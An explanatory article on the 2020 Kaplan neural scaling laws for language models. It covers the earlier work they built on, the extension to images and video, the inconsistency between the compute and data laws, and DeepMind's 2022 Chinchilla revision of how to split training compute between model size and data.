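# The 2020 neural scaling laws as a tool for forecasting and planning AI development

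## What a scaling law is and why one was wanted

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's error to the size of the network and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training many networks of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company OpenAI, gives the best-known examples. They found that the error of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, falls along a smooth, simple curve as network size, data or computation grows. Laboratories have since used such curves to decide how large a model to train, and forecasters have used them to estimate when AI will reach given abilities. Both uses depend on exactly what the curves predict, which is a measure of error called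 the loss.

### Loss, model size, data and compute

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. During training, a program adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of one in twenty gives 3.0. The loss (also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity) is the average penalty over text the model did not train on, and lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8.

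Although people don't use a language model for its loss, it reflects small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss, and researchers can compute it on any text the model wasn't trained on.

Papers on scaling laws often use three symbols. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and is the usual measure of its size. D is the number of tokens used in training. C is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

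The three are tied together. For each token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so making a prediction (the forward pass) costs about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust every parameter (the backward pass) costs about twice as much, or 4N. That makes 6N operations per token, and over the whole of training:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The rule leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text a model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues considered this computation small for their own models but warned that it could distort the results for very long texts.

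### Power laws and their exponents

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For example, if an invented model family has a loss of 4.00 at $10^{18}$ FLOP, and its loss falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, the loss is 3.60 at $10^{19}$ FLOP and 3.24 at $10^{20}$. The formula is $L = aC^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is loss and $C$ is compute. Taking logarithms gives $\log L = \log a - \alpha \log C$, the equation of a straight line, which is why researchers plot these results on axes where each step multiplies the value by ten. The exponent $\alpha$, about 0.046 in this example, sets how steeply the line falls.

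Because the exponent is so small, each 10% improvement in the example takes ten times as much compute as the one before, and halving the loss would take nearly four million times the compute. The law is still attractive because, as Lu (2026) writes in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, scaling laws "make progress predictable despite diminishing returns". A laboratory that knows how much compute the next improvement will take can decide whether it is worth pursuing.

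A power law of this simple form can't hold forever, because it would eventually bring the loss close to zero, and text is partly unpredictable. Many sentences could continue in several reasonable ways, and no model can predict with certainty which one the writer chose. The loss from this uncertainty is called the irreducible loss. Adding it to the formula as a constant $E$ gives $L = aC^{-\alpha} + E$, where only the first term shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses a formula of this kind. Kaplan and colleagues left the constant out, though they noted that their curves would eventually have to level off.

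Including the constant makes little difference until models are large, when it matters a great deal. The table compares the invented family above with a second invented family, which has an irreducible loss of 2.00 and a remainder that falls by 20% with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, no irreducible part | Loss, irreducible part of 2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 4.00 | 4.00 |
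| $10^{19}$ | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| $10^{20}$ | 3.24 | 3.28 |
| $10^{22}$ | 2.62 | 2.82 |
| $10^{24}$ | 2.13 | 2.52 |
| $10^{26}$ | 1.72 | 2.34 |

A researcher with measurements only up to $10^{20}$ FLOP would struggle to tell the two formulas apart, since they differ by about 1% at most over that range. At $10^{26}$ FLOP, the first formula gives a loss that no model could reach if the second is right.

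A fitted curve can be used for interpolation, which means estimating results inside the range of the runs already measured, or for extrapolation, which means estimating results beyond it. A close fit justifies interpolation, but extrapolation also needs a reason to think that the same curve continues, and in 2020 no theory provided one. Kaplan and colleagues listed this first among their caveats, writing that without a theory it is hard to determine when the laws can be trusted.

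A second limit is that the laws of 2020, and the revised ones of 2022, describe only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, describes pretrained models as approximators of the distribution of their training data, and adds that this description changes with reinforcement learning. A curve for pretraining loss does not directly show what post-training will add.

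### Planning a run that happens once

The largest training runs cost too much to repeat. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) states that training a large model is usually feasible only once, which rules out adjusting settings by trial and error. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI says it worked to make large runs predictable from small ones because extensive tuning at full size was not feasible.

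A laboratory has to choose the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, before a run begins, and the compute budget alone does not determine them. With $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, it could train a model of 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, or one of 100 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The two models will generally have different losses. The compute-optimal split between model size and data is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

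A scaling law lets a laboratory cheaply estimate the best way to split a compute budget between model size and training data. The laboratory trains a set of small models of various sizes on various amounts of data, fits a formula to their losses, and solves the formula for the best split at the full budget. Laboratories commit a great deal of money on the basis of this extrapolation, and the answer has already changed once. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind later advised growing model size and data at the same rate in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the model Chinchilla.

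Laboratories also don't always want compute-optimal training, because the definition leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so a smaller model costs less each time it is used. Laboratories therefore often overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more tokens than the compute-optimal number. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this deliberately to make the model cheaper to run.

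Predictability helps teams raise money as well as choose settings. The AI researcher Sam Bowman (quoted in Willison 2023) called this kind of precise prediction unusual in the history of software and a powerful tool for attracting investment, since it lets a team propose a training project costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the result will have economic value.

### Work before 2020

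*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the Chinese internet company Baidu, showed that error could fall predictably as training data grew. It covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each domain, the researchers divided a large training set into nested subsets, each about twice the size of the last, searched for the model size that did best on each subset, and plotted the lowest error against the amount of data. Error followed a power law in all four domains. The experiments took roughly 50 years of processor time on graphics chips.

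The exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured were much smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that existing theory mostly predicted. At an exponent of 0.5, a fourfold increase in data halves the error. For models that predict words, they measured about 0.066, at which halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times the data. They also found that changing a model's design moved the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. If that holds generally, a forecast based on the slope would remain valid after the design changed.

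Their larger runs tended to drift above the curve. The group attributed this to poor settings, and further tuning closed much of the gap. This is sensible practice, but it makes the law harder to refute, because a run that misses the curve counts against it only after someone has ruled out bad tuning. The study also found that the best model size grew more slowly than the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that they had found the opposite, an early disagreement about how to divide resources between model size and data.

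The Baidu curves related error to data, with a fresh search for the best model at every step. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, wanted to answer a practical pair of questions: how much data does a given level of performance require, and how big a model? They put both quantities into one formula, which in the letters used here reads

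$$\text{error} = aD^{-\alpha} + bN^{-\beta} + c$$

with c as the irreducible part, together with a correction for models so small that they do little better than guess. They tested it on six image datasets and three text datasets, and they kept interpolation and extrapolation apart. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a formula fitted to runs of all sizes had relative errors under 2%. When they fitted it only to runs with at most a sixteenth of the full model size and an eighth of the data, its predictions for the larger runs were off by 4.5% on average for the images and 0.5% for the text.

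That is a good result, but the extrapolation was modest. Sixteen times the parameters and eight times the data make 128 times the compute, and the largest language models in the study had about 41 million parameters. Planning a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can require a much larger extrapolation. For GPT-4, OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Rosenfeld and colleagues also used their formula to derive the ratio of model size to data that reaches a given error with the least compute. They had therefore published the compute-optimal question and a method for answering it before OpenAI's study came out.

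Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing very fast. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000 times. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of progress in computer chips, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. Growth has since been slower but still rapid. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

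Amodei and Hernandez chose compute because it was "unusually quantifiable", while the other two drivers of progress they listed, new algorithms and data, were hard to track. They said the trend mattered to governments too, because responsible policy requires foresight. However, OpenAI offered only a general observation about the link between compute and results, that within many domains more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance".

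In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a historical case for that observation. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build in human knowledge, and that in each field general methods that used growing computation had eventually done better. The essay persuaded many people to pursue scale, but it does not give a rate of improvement, so readers could not use it to estimate how much ten times more compute would help.

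Kaplan and colleagues gave a rate of improvement, at least for language models and in units of loss. People interested in forecasting and policy saw the work before publication. The acknowledgements thank, among others, Hernandez, Jack Clark, who then led policy at OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who published a long forecast of AI progress later that year. The acknowledgements are evidence only of early interest, and the paper does not predict when models will gain any particular ability.

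Using the paper's curves to make a forecast or a spending plan depends on three claims, any of which could fail while the others hold. The first is that loss is predictable, so the loss of a large training run can be estimated from much smaller runs. The second is that loss indicates what a model can do, such as how it will score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Kaplan and colleagues left this open and warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. The third is that the best way to divide compute between model size and training text is known, so a laboratory with a fixed budget can work out how much of each to use.

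## The 2020 training experiments

Kaplan and colleagues published their results on 23 January 2020. Almost all the models they trained were Transformers, the kind of neural network that has dominated language modelling since its introduction in 2017. They used the laws they fitted to work out how to allocate a given amount of compute, and found that two of the laws would eventually contradict each other.

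### How the runs were set up

The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The training text was WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages totaling about 23 billion tokens. Reddit users had linked to each page, and it had earned at least three points of "karma", a rough sign that somebody found it useful. The team held back 660 million tokens for measuring the loss, and in some experiments trained on subsets as small as 22 million tokens.

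Most runs lasted 250,000 steps. At each step, the model processed a batch of 524,288 tokens and the training program adjusted its parameters. A full run processed about 131 billion tokens, so a model trained on the whole collection went through it nearly six times. The learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, rose over the first 3,000 steps and then fell smoothly to zero by the end.

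Kaplan and colleagues left out of N the parameters in a model's embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and in a smaller table for positions in the text. With embeddings included, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size. Without them, models of different depths fell on a single line. The choice hardly matters for a large model. Their 48-layer model had about 1.5 billion counted parameters and about 80 million in its token table, but a two-layer model from the same study had about 0.4 million counted parameters and 6.4 million in the table.

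### Three power laws

Each of the three basic laws describes the loss when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The law for model size applies to models trained on ample text until further training would barely lower the loss. The law for data applies to large models trained on limited text until the loss on unseen text stops falling. The law for compute assumes the best model size for each compute budget. In this law, C is in petaflop-days, each equal to $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP.

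| Resource | Exponent | Loss after doubling it | Loss after ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.95 of before | 0.84 of before | about 9,100 times |
| Tokens | 0.095 | 0.94 of before | 0.80 of before | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 0.97 of before | 0.89 of before | about 1 million times |

Compute has the smallest exponent because extra compute has to pay for a larger model and for more training at once.

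Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) explains that the famous graphs of these laws make the returns to scaling look better than they are. The line for compute crosses its panel from corner to corner, but the loss falls only from about 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. Both axes are logarithmic and cropped to fit the data, so the line's steepness on the page doesn't show how fast the loss falls.

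The compute law is also a less direct measurement than it appears on the graph. Most runs used the same batch size, which wastes compute at some stages of training, so Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much compute each run would have needed with smaller batches. The unadjusted data give an exponent of 0.057, but they recommended the adjusted figure of 0.050 for predictions. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the losses predicted by the two exponents differ by about 5%.

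There is less evidence for the data law than for the compute and model-size laws. The fits cover about eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little over two in data. The data law also comes from a single model of roughly 700 million parameters, trained on subsets of different sizes.

The team found that, for a Transformer of a given size, having many narrow layers or a few wide ones makes little difference to the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect, although networks with a single layer or extreme proportions did worse. This made the laws much easier to use, because someone forecasting the loss of a future Transformer would need to know its size but not its exact design.

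This holds only within the Transformer family. The team also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTMs matched Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

The laws also held for other kinds of text. The team tested its models on books, Wikipedia and a general web crawl without training on any of them. The loss was somewhat higher than on WebText2, but it fell in parallel as models grew. A model's loss on these texts depended almost entirely on its WebText2 loss, not on its depth or how long it had trained.

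### Size and data together

A real project has a limited model and limited text at the same time. For this case the team proposed a joint formula:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

Here $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_D$ are the exponents for model size and data, and $N_c$ and $D_c$ are constants. With unlimited text, the data term disappears and the formula becomes the law for model size, while with an unlimited model it becomes the law for data. The team also wanted a change of vocabulary to only rescale the loss, and it assumed, with admittedly weaker support, that the penalty for limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/D when D is large. Fitting the joint formula directly gave slightly different constants from the separate laws: $\alpha_N = 0.076$, $\alpha_D = 0.103$, $N_c = 6.4 \times 10^{13}$ and $D_c = 1.8 \times 10^{13}$.

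The formula shows how a shortage of one resource limits the benefit of adding the other. If a laboratory enlarges a model from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss falls by 16% with unlimited text, by about 8% with 2.2 billion tokens, and by less than 2% with 220 million tokens. The last reduction is so small because the larger model mostly overfits, learning peculiarities of its training text that do not help with new text.

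The fit was good except on the smallest subset, where the model went through all its text every 40 steps. This joint form later fell out of favour, but *Skaling*, a paper from August 2026, returns to it, combining the 2020 coupling of size and data with exponents in the style of the Chinchilla study. On one large collection of runs, its error in extrapolating to bigger models was about a third of that of the Chinchilla formula, which adds separate terms for size and data.

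Kaplan and colleagues used the joint formula to estimate how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting. Two runs that differ only in their random starting point typically end with losses about 0.02 apart, so the team asked how much text would keep the overfitting penalty below that level:

$$D \gtrsim 5{,}000 \times N^{0.74}$$

For a model of 1 billion parameters, this comes to about 23 billion tokens, almost exactly the size of WebText2. A model eight times as large needs nearly five times as much text. This rule applies to models trained to convergence and does not describe how to reach a given loss with the least compute.

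### How to spend a compute budget

To find the cheapest way, the team needed to know how loss falls during training as well as where it ends up. On plentiful text, one formula fitted the learning curves of models of all sizes, apart from the first stretch of each run:

$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size. The size term, which contains N, is the loss the model would reach if training continued indefinitely. The training term, which contains S, is the additional loss from stopping after S steps.

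A run of S steps with batches of B tokens processes BS tokens, so training a model with N parameters takes 6NBS of compute. With fixed compute, a larger model trains for fewer steps. At the best model size, making the model 1% larger and the run 1% shorter would leave the loss unchanged. The larger model lowers the size term by 0.077%, and the shorter run raises the training term by 0.76%. These changes cancel when the training term is about a tenth of the size term. A laboratory therefore gets the lowest loss for its compute by stopping training when the loss is still about 10% above the level at which it would flatten out.

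More training steps would still help at this point, but a laboratory would gain more by using the same compute to train a larger model.

By the same formula, cutting the loss by 10% while keeping the two terms in proportion requires a model about 3.9 times as large, because the exponent for model size is so small, but only 15% more training steps. The team also found that the most efficient batch size grows as the loss falls, and is about 1.65 times as large for a 10% lower loss. With 3.9 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens, the improvement takes about 7.5 times the compute.

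Kaplan and colleagues also measured the best model size at each budget directly from their runs. The result was

$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

With ten times the compute, then, a laboratory should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens. The team reported 0.71 for the first exponent when it used the learning-curve formula instead, and took the near match as support. (The rounded exponents printed in the paper give about 0.68.)

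As compute increases, the best model size grows much faster than the amount of training data, and the team wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". At 1 petaflop-day, by the team's adjusted measure of compute, the best model has 1.3 billion parameters and trains on 20 billion tokens, or 15 tokens per parameter. At 1,000 petaflop-days, it has about 200 billion parameters and trains on 130 billion tokens, or less than one token per parameter.

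Researchers at the time usually trained smaller models almost to convergence. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.7 times as large could reach the same loss as one stopped 2% above its converged loss, in about an eighth of the steps and with 65% less compute.

This allocation rule is easy to confuse with the rule for avoiding overfitting. Under the allocation rule, data grows as $N^{0.37}$, where $N$ is model size, so a model eight times as large gets about 2.2 times as much text. The overfitting rule, with an exponent of 0.74, requires nearly five times as much. Even *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, gives 0.74 as the team's exponent for dividing compute.

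The team estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss, which makes the best size hard to pin down from experiments. This matters little for runs close to the measured range, but a small error in the exponent compounds over a long extrapolation. If the exponent of 0.73 is too high by 0.1, the recommended model is about twice the best size after a thousandfold increase in compute and four times the best size after a millionfold increase. The exponent did turn out to be too high. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes this mainly to leaving embedding parameters out of the count and to the small size of the models.

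### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020, much of the same team tested whether the laws applied only to text in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). They trained Transformers to predict the next piece of an image, a video, an image paired with a caption, or the answer to a computer-generated mathematics problem. They used about 100 million web pictures, shrunk to various sizes, for images and about 100 hours of clips for video.

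The curves were smooth in every domain, but most visibly levelled off, so the researchers added an irreducible loss to the power laws for model size and compute. The table gives some of the fits for compute.

| Data | Irreducible loss per token | Exponent for compute | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | no estimate | 0.048 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
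| Images, 16 by 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

The losses are not comparable across rows, because an image token is quite different from a text token. The image exponents describe only the part of the loss above the floor, while the text exponent describes the whole loss, so the exponents do not show that image models improve several times faster than language models.

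Henighan and colleagues interpreted the floor as the true unpredictability of the data, and the rest of the loss as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true probabilities. The image results partly support this. For 16-by-16 images, the estimated floor was 2,013 per image when they extrapolated to unlimited data and 2,023 when they extrapolated to unlimited compute. Models with about a billion parameters came close to the floor for the smallest images.

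The mathematics results show that a fitted floor can reflect the limits of the training data and training method as well as real unpredictability. The answer to a mathematics problem follows entirely from the question, so a perfect model would have a loss of zero. Yet on problems harder than those in training, the fitted floor was 0.28 for loss plotted against model size and 0.14 for loss plotted against compute.

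The researchers could not estimate a floor for text, which matters most to forecasters, even with results from the largest language models of the day, so they could say that the language curve would bend but could not predict where.

The best model size also grew with compute, roughly as $C^{0.7}$, for every kind of data, which the researchers had not expected. This supported the advice to put most new compute into larger models, but less strongly than it seemed to, because the new experiments varied the data while keeping the network type, the way of counting parameters and much of the method for finding the best size. They could show that the rule was not a quirk of English web text, but an error in the shared method would have appeared in every domain. The researchers also cautioned that none of their models had yet reached the range where the rule calls for far fewer tokens than parameters.

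The study also gave early evidence on whether loss tracks ability. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate 32-by-32 images and trained them further to classify photographs. Classification errors kept falling along a power law as models grew, even at sizes where the image-generating loss had almost stopped improving. Larger models can therefore be more useful even when their loss is barely lower. In mathematics, models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems, so size helped only by lowering the loss.

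### Two laws that cannot both hold

Kaplan and colleagues noticed in their first paper that if data grows only as $C^{0.27}$, as the allocation rule implies, the compute law eventually gives a lower loss than the data law allows for that amount of text. The table applies the constants published in the paper.

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Best model size | Tokens | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss the data law allows |
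|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 trillion | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

In the last row, the compute law gives a lower loss than the data law allows for a model of any size trained on so little text, so at least one of the laws must fail before that point. The team estimated that the two laws cross near 10,000 petaflop-days, $10^{12}$ parameters, $10^{12}$ tokens and a loss of 1.7, and warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. Only the first row is within the range of model sizes the team had trained.

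The overfitting rule leads to the same problem. At the best model size, it requires data to grow as $C^{0.54}$, an exponent twice that of the allocation rule. If a laboratory followed the allocation rule far enough, its models would overfit even if no training text were repeated, which is hard to make sense of.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the more obvious reading of the crossing was that the laws break down at or before that point. They also conjectured that it may mark the point where a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in natural language, in which case 1.7 would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss per token of their text.

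Henighan and colleagues found the same inconsistency in their image models and proposed a less dramatic explanation. Larger models learn more from each token the first time they see it, which is why enlarging the model was a better use of compute than adding text in the range the team had studied. But a model can't learn more from a text than the text contains, so as models grow and a single pass comes closer to extracting everything available, enlarging the model further helps less. Eventually the loss can fall only as fast as the data law allows, and more of any additional compute has to go into training on more text.

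If that is correct, the compute law bends near the crossing and the allocation rule changes with it. Henighan and colleagues wrote that the best balance between model size and data "may eventually change", but their fits were too imprecise to date the crossing, which moved a long way when the exponent for the best model size shifted by 5%.

For planners, this warning was more serious than the general remark that every power law must end, because it placed the crossing at about $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP by the estimate that Forethought cites, more than twenty times as much. Planners could not have extended all the 2020 formulas at once to a run of that size.

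### How far the fits reach

The experiments best support predictions of the loss of a somewhat larger model trained in the same way. Li and colleagues count between 40 and 150 runs behind each law, more than in most of the papers they surveyed. The trend in model size stayed straight across six orders of magnitude, but Li and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can cover beyond its data.

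The constants are also specific to one dataset. Kaplan and colleagues noted that $N_c$, $D_c$ and the corresponding constant for compute depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. A laboratory with a different vocabulary or mix of text can reuse only the general form of the 2020 formulas and has to fit its own curve to predict its loss.

Some of the fitting choices matter more for extrapolation than for the fit itself. The team left one-layer models out of the fits for size and compute because they produced a visible lump in the data, and left the largest models out of the size fit because they had not fully converged. Both decisions are defensible, and the team said that including these models changed the results only marginally. Outsiders could not easily check this because, as Li and colleagues record, the paper came without code, trained models or a description of the fitting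 method. The exclusion of the largest models matters for forecasting because they are closest to the sizes a forecaster cares about.

The allocation rule's weakest point is the training recipe. The team tried many learning-rate schedules on a model of 3 million parameters and found that the choice made little difference as long as the learning rate, summed over the run, was high enough and fell close to zero by the end. But the allocation rule depends on the loss of models partway through training, when the rate is still high. In the paper's closing caveats, the team acknowledges that the best learning rate may be higher for short runs than for long ones. It had not tried higher rates on short runs, even though its rule was to train large models in short runs.

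## The 2022 Chinchilla experiments

In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind challenged the 2020 rule for dividing training compute between model size and data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they concluded that the two should grow at about the same rate, and that by this standard the largest language models of the day were several times too large for the compute used to train them.

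### How the team set up the runs

The team trained more than 400 models, with about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens. The text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and computer code, which was large enough that no run had to repeat any text. Most of the models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million. The team also counted embedding parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out.

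Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the schedule for the learning rate, the size of each adjustment in training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for almost every run and had taken losses from partway through. The 2022 team trained each model for several different lengths and matched the schedule to each run, so that the learning rate reached a tenth of its peak just as training ended. They also tested schedules up to five times as long as the run, and found that the final loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% too long. A loss measured partway through a long run therefore overstates the loss that a shorter run would reach with its own schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues considered this one reason why the 2020 study had reached a different answer.

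### Three ways to find the best model size

The team estimated the best model size in three ways. The simplest used the training curves. The team trained each model size, up to about 10 billion parameters, four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, it then noted which model had the lowest loss and how many tokens that model had processed. In power laws fitted to these points, the best model size and the best number of tokens both grew with compute as $C^{0.50}$. Every point fell in the last 15% of its run, when the learning rate was close to its minimum.

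For the fixed-compute method, the team chose nine budgets between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each one. The largest budget can train a model of 1 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, but a model of 16 billion on only about 31 billion. A model that is too small can't make good use of so much text, and one that is too large sees too little, so the final loss is lowest at a size in between. The team estimated this best size by fitting a parabola to the losses at each budget and taking its lowest point. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.51, although *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in parabola fits of this kind. When the team repeated the method on other data, the exponent for model size was 0.50 on a public collection of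 web text and 0.53 on computer code.

The remaining method fits a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The team estimated $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. The two penalties add up in this formula, whereas in the 2020 joint formula a shortage of data changed how much a larger model helped.

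The formula also gives a value for the irreducible loss for text, which Henighan and colleagues had been unable to estimate. This value, 1.69, is very close to the 1.7 that Kaplan and colleagues had suggested from where two of their laws crossed, but that is probably a coincidence because the two teams used different vocabularies and text. The estimate is also uncertain, since Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, got 1.82 when they fitted the same formula to data they had reconstructed from DeepMind's graphs.

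### From the formula to the best split

Finding the best split from the formula takes only a little algebra. With compute fixed, a model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. The larger model lowers the size penalty by $\alpha$ percent, and the shorter run raises the data penalty by $\beta$ percent. At the best size, these changes cancel:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

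Replacing $D$ with $C/6N$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

Model size and data would grow at the same rate if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, but $\beta$ is a little smaller, so the data penalty shrinks more slowly and data has to grow slightly faster. The team reported exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for tokens. In the 2020 learning-curve formula, the exponents were 0.077 for model size and 0.76 for training steps, and this tenfold difference pushed the 2020 rule towards very large models.

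The table compares the three results. Its last column gives the best model size for the compute that DeepMind used to train Gopher, a 2021 model with 280 billion parameters.

| Method | Exponent for model size (10th to 90th percentile) | Exponent for tokens | Best size for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 (0.488 to 0.502) | 0.50 | 67 billion |
| Fixed compute | 0.49 (0.462 to 0.534) | 0.51 | 63 billion |
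| Fitted formula | 0.46 (0.454 to 0.455) | 0.54 | 40 billion |

All three exponents for model size are far below the 2020 value of 0.73. The three estimates are not fully independent, because the formula was fitted to final losses from the other two sets of runs, and every run used one laboratory's training recipe. The ranges in brackets also understate the uncertainty. The team calculated them by refitting to random samples of its own data, which captures the scatter between runs but misses any error in the method. The range for the fitted formula excludes the estimate from the training curves, and Besiroglu and colleagues call it implausibly tight for about 400 observations.

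### The 2020 and 2022 rules compared

The table below applies the two rules to a laboratory that already has a well-sized model and gets more compute. The 2022 columns use an exponent of 0.50 for both model size and training data.

| Increase in compute | Parameters, 2020 rule | Tokens, 2020 rule | Parameters, 2022 rule | Tokens, 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
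| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |

Suppose the laboratory starts with a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. With 100 times the compute, it would train a model of 29 billion parameters on about 70 billion tokens under the 2020 rule, or one of 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens under the 2022 rule.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two rules against each other at $10^{21}$ FLOP, close to the compute of the largest 2020 runs. The 2020 paper's rule gave a best size of 4.68 billion parameters, and their own training curves gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The gap should be only about 0.02 according to the fitted formula, but that is still much larger than the random variation between runs. When the team trained a model of 1.1 billion parameters five times on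 different samples of text, the losses had a standard deviation of less than 0.003.

Henighan and colleagues had already suggested that the best balance might shift towards data in much larger runs. But in this small test, the 2020 rule did worse at a budget only slightly above the largest in the 2020 experiments, so such a shift can't be the whole explanation.

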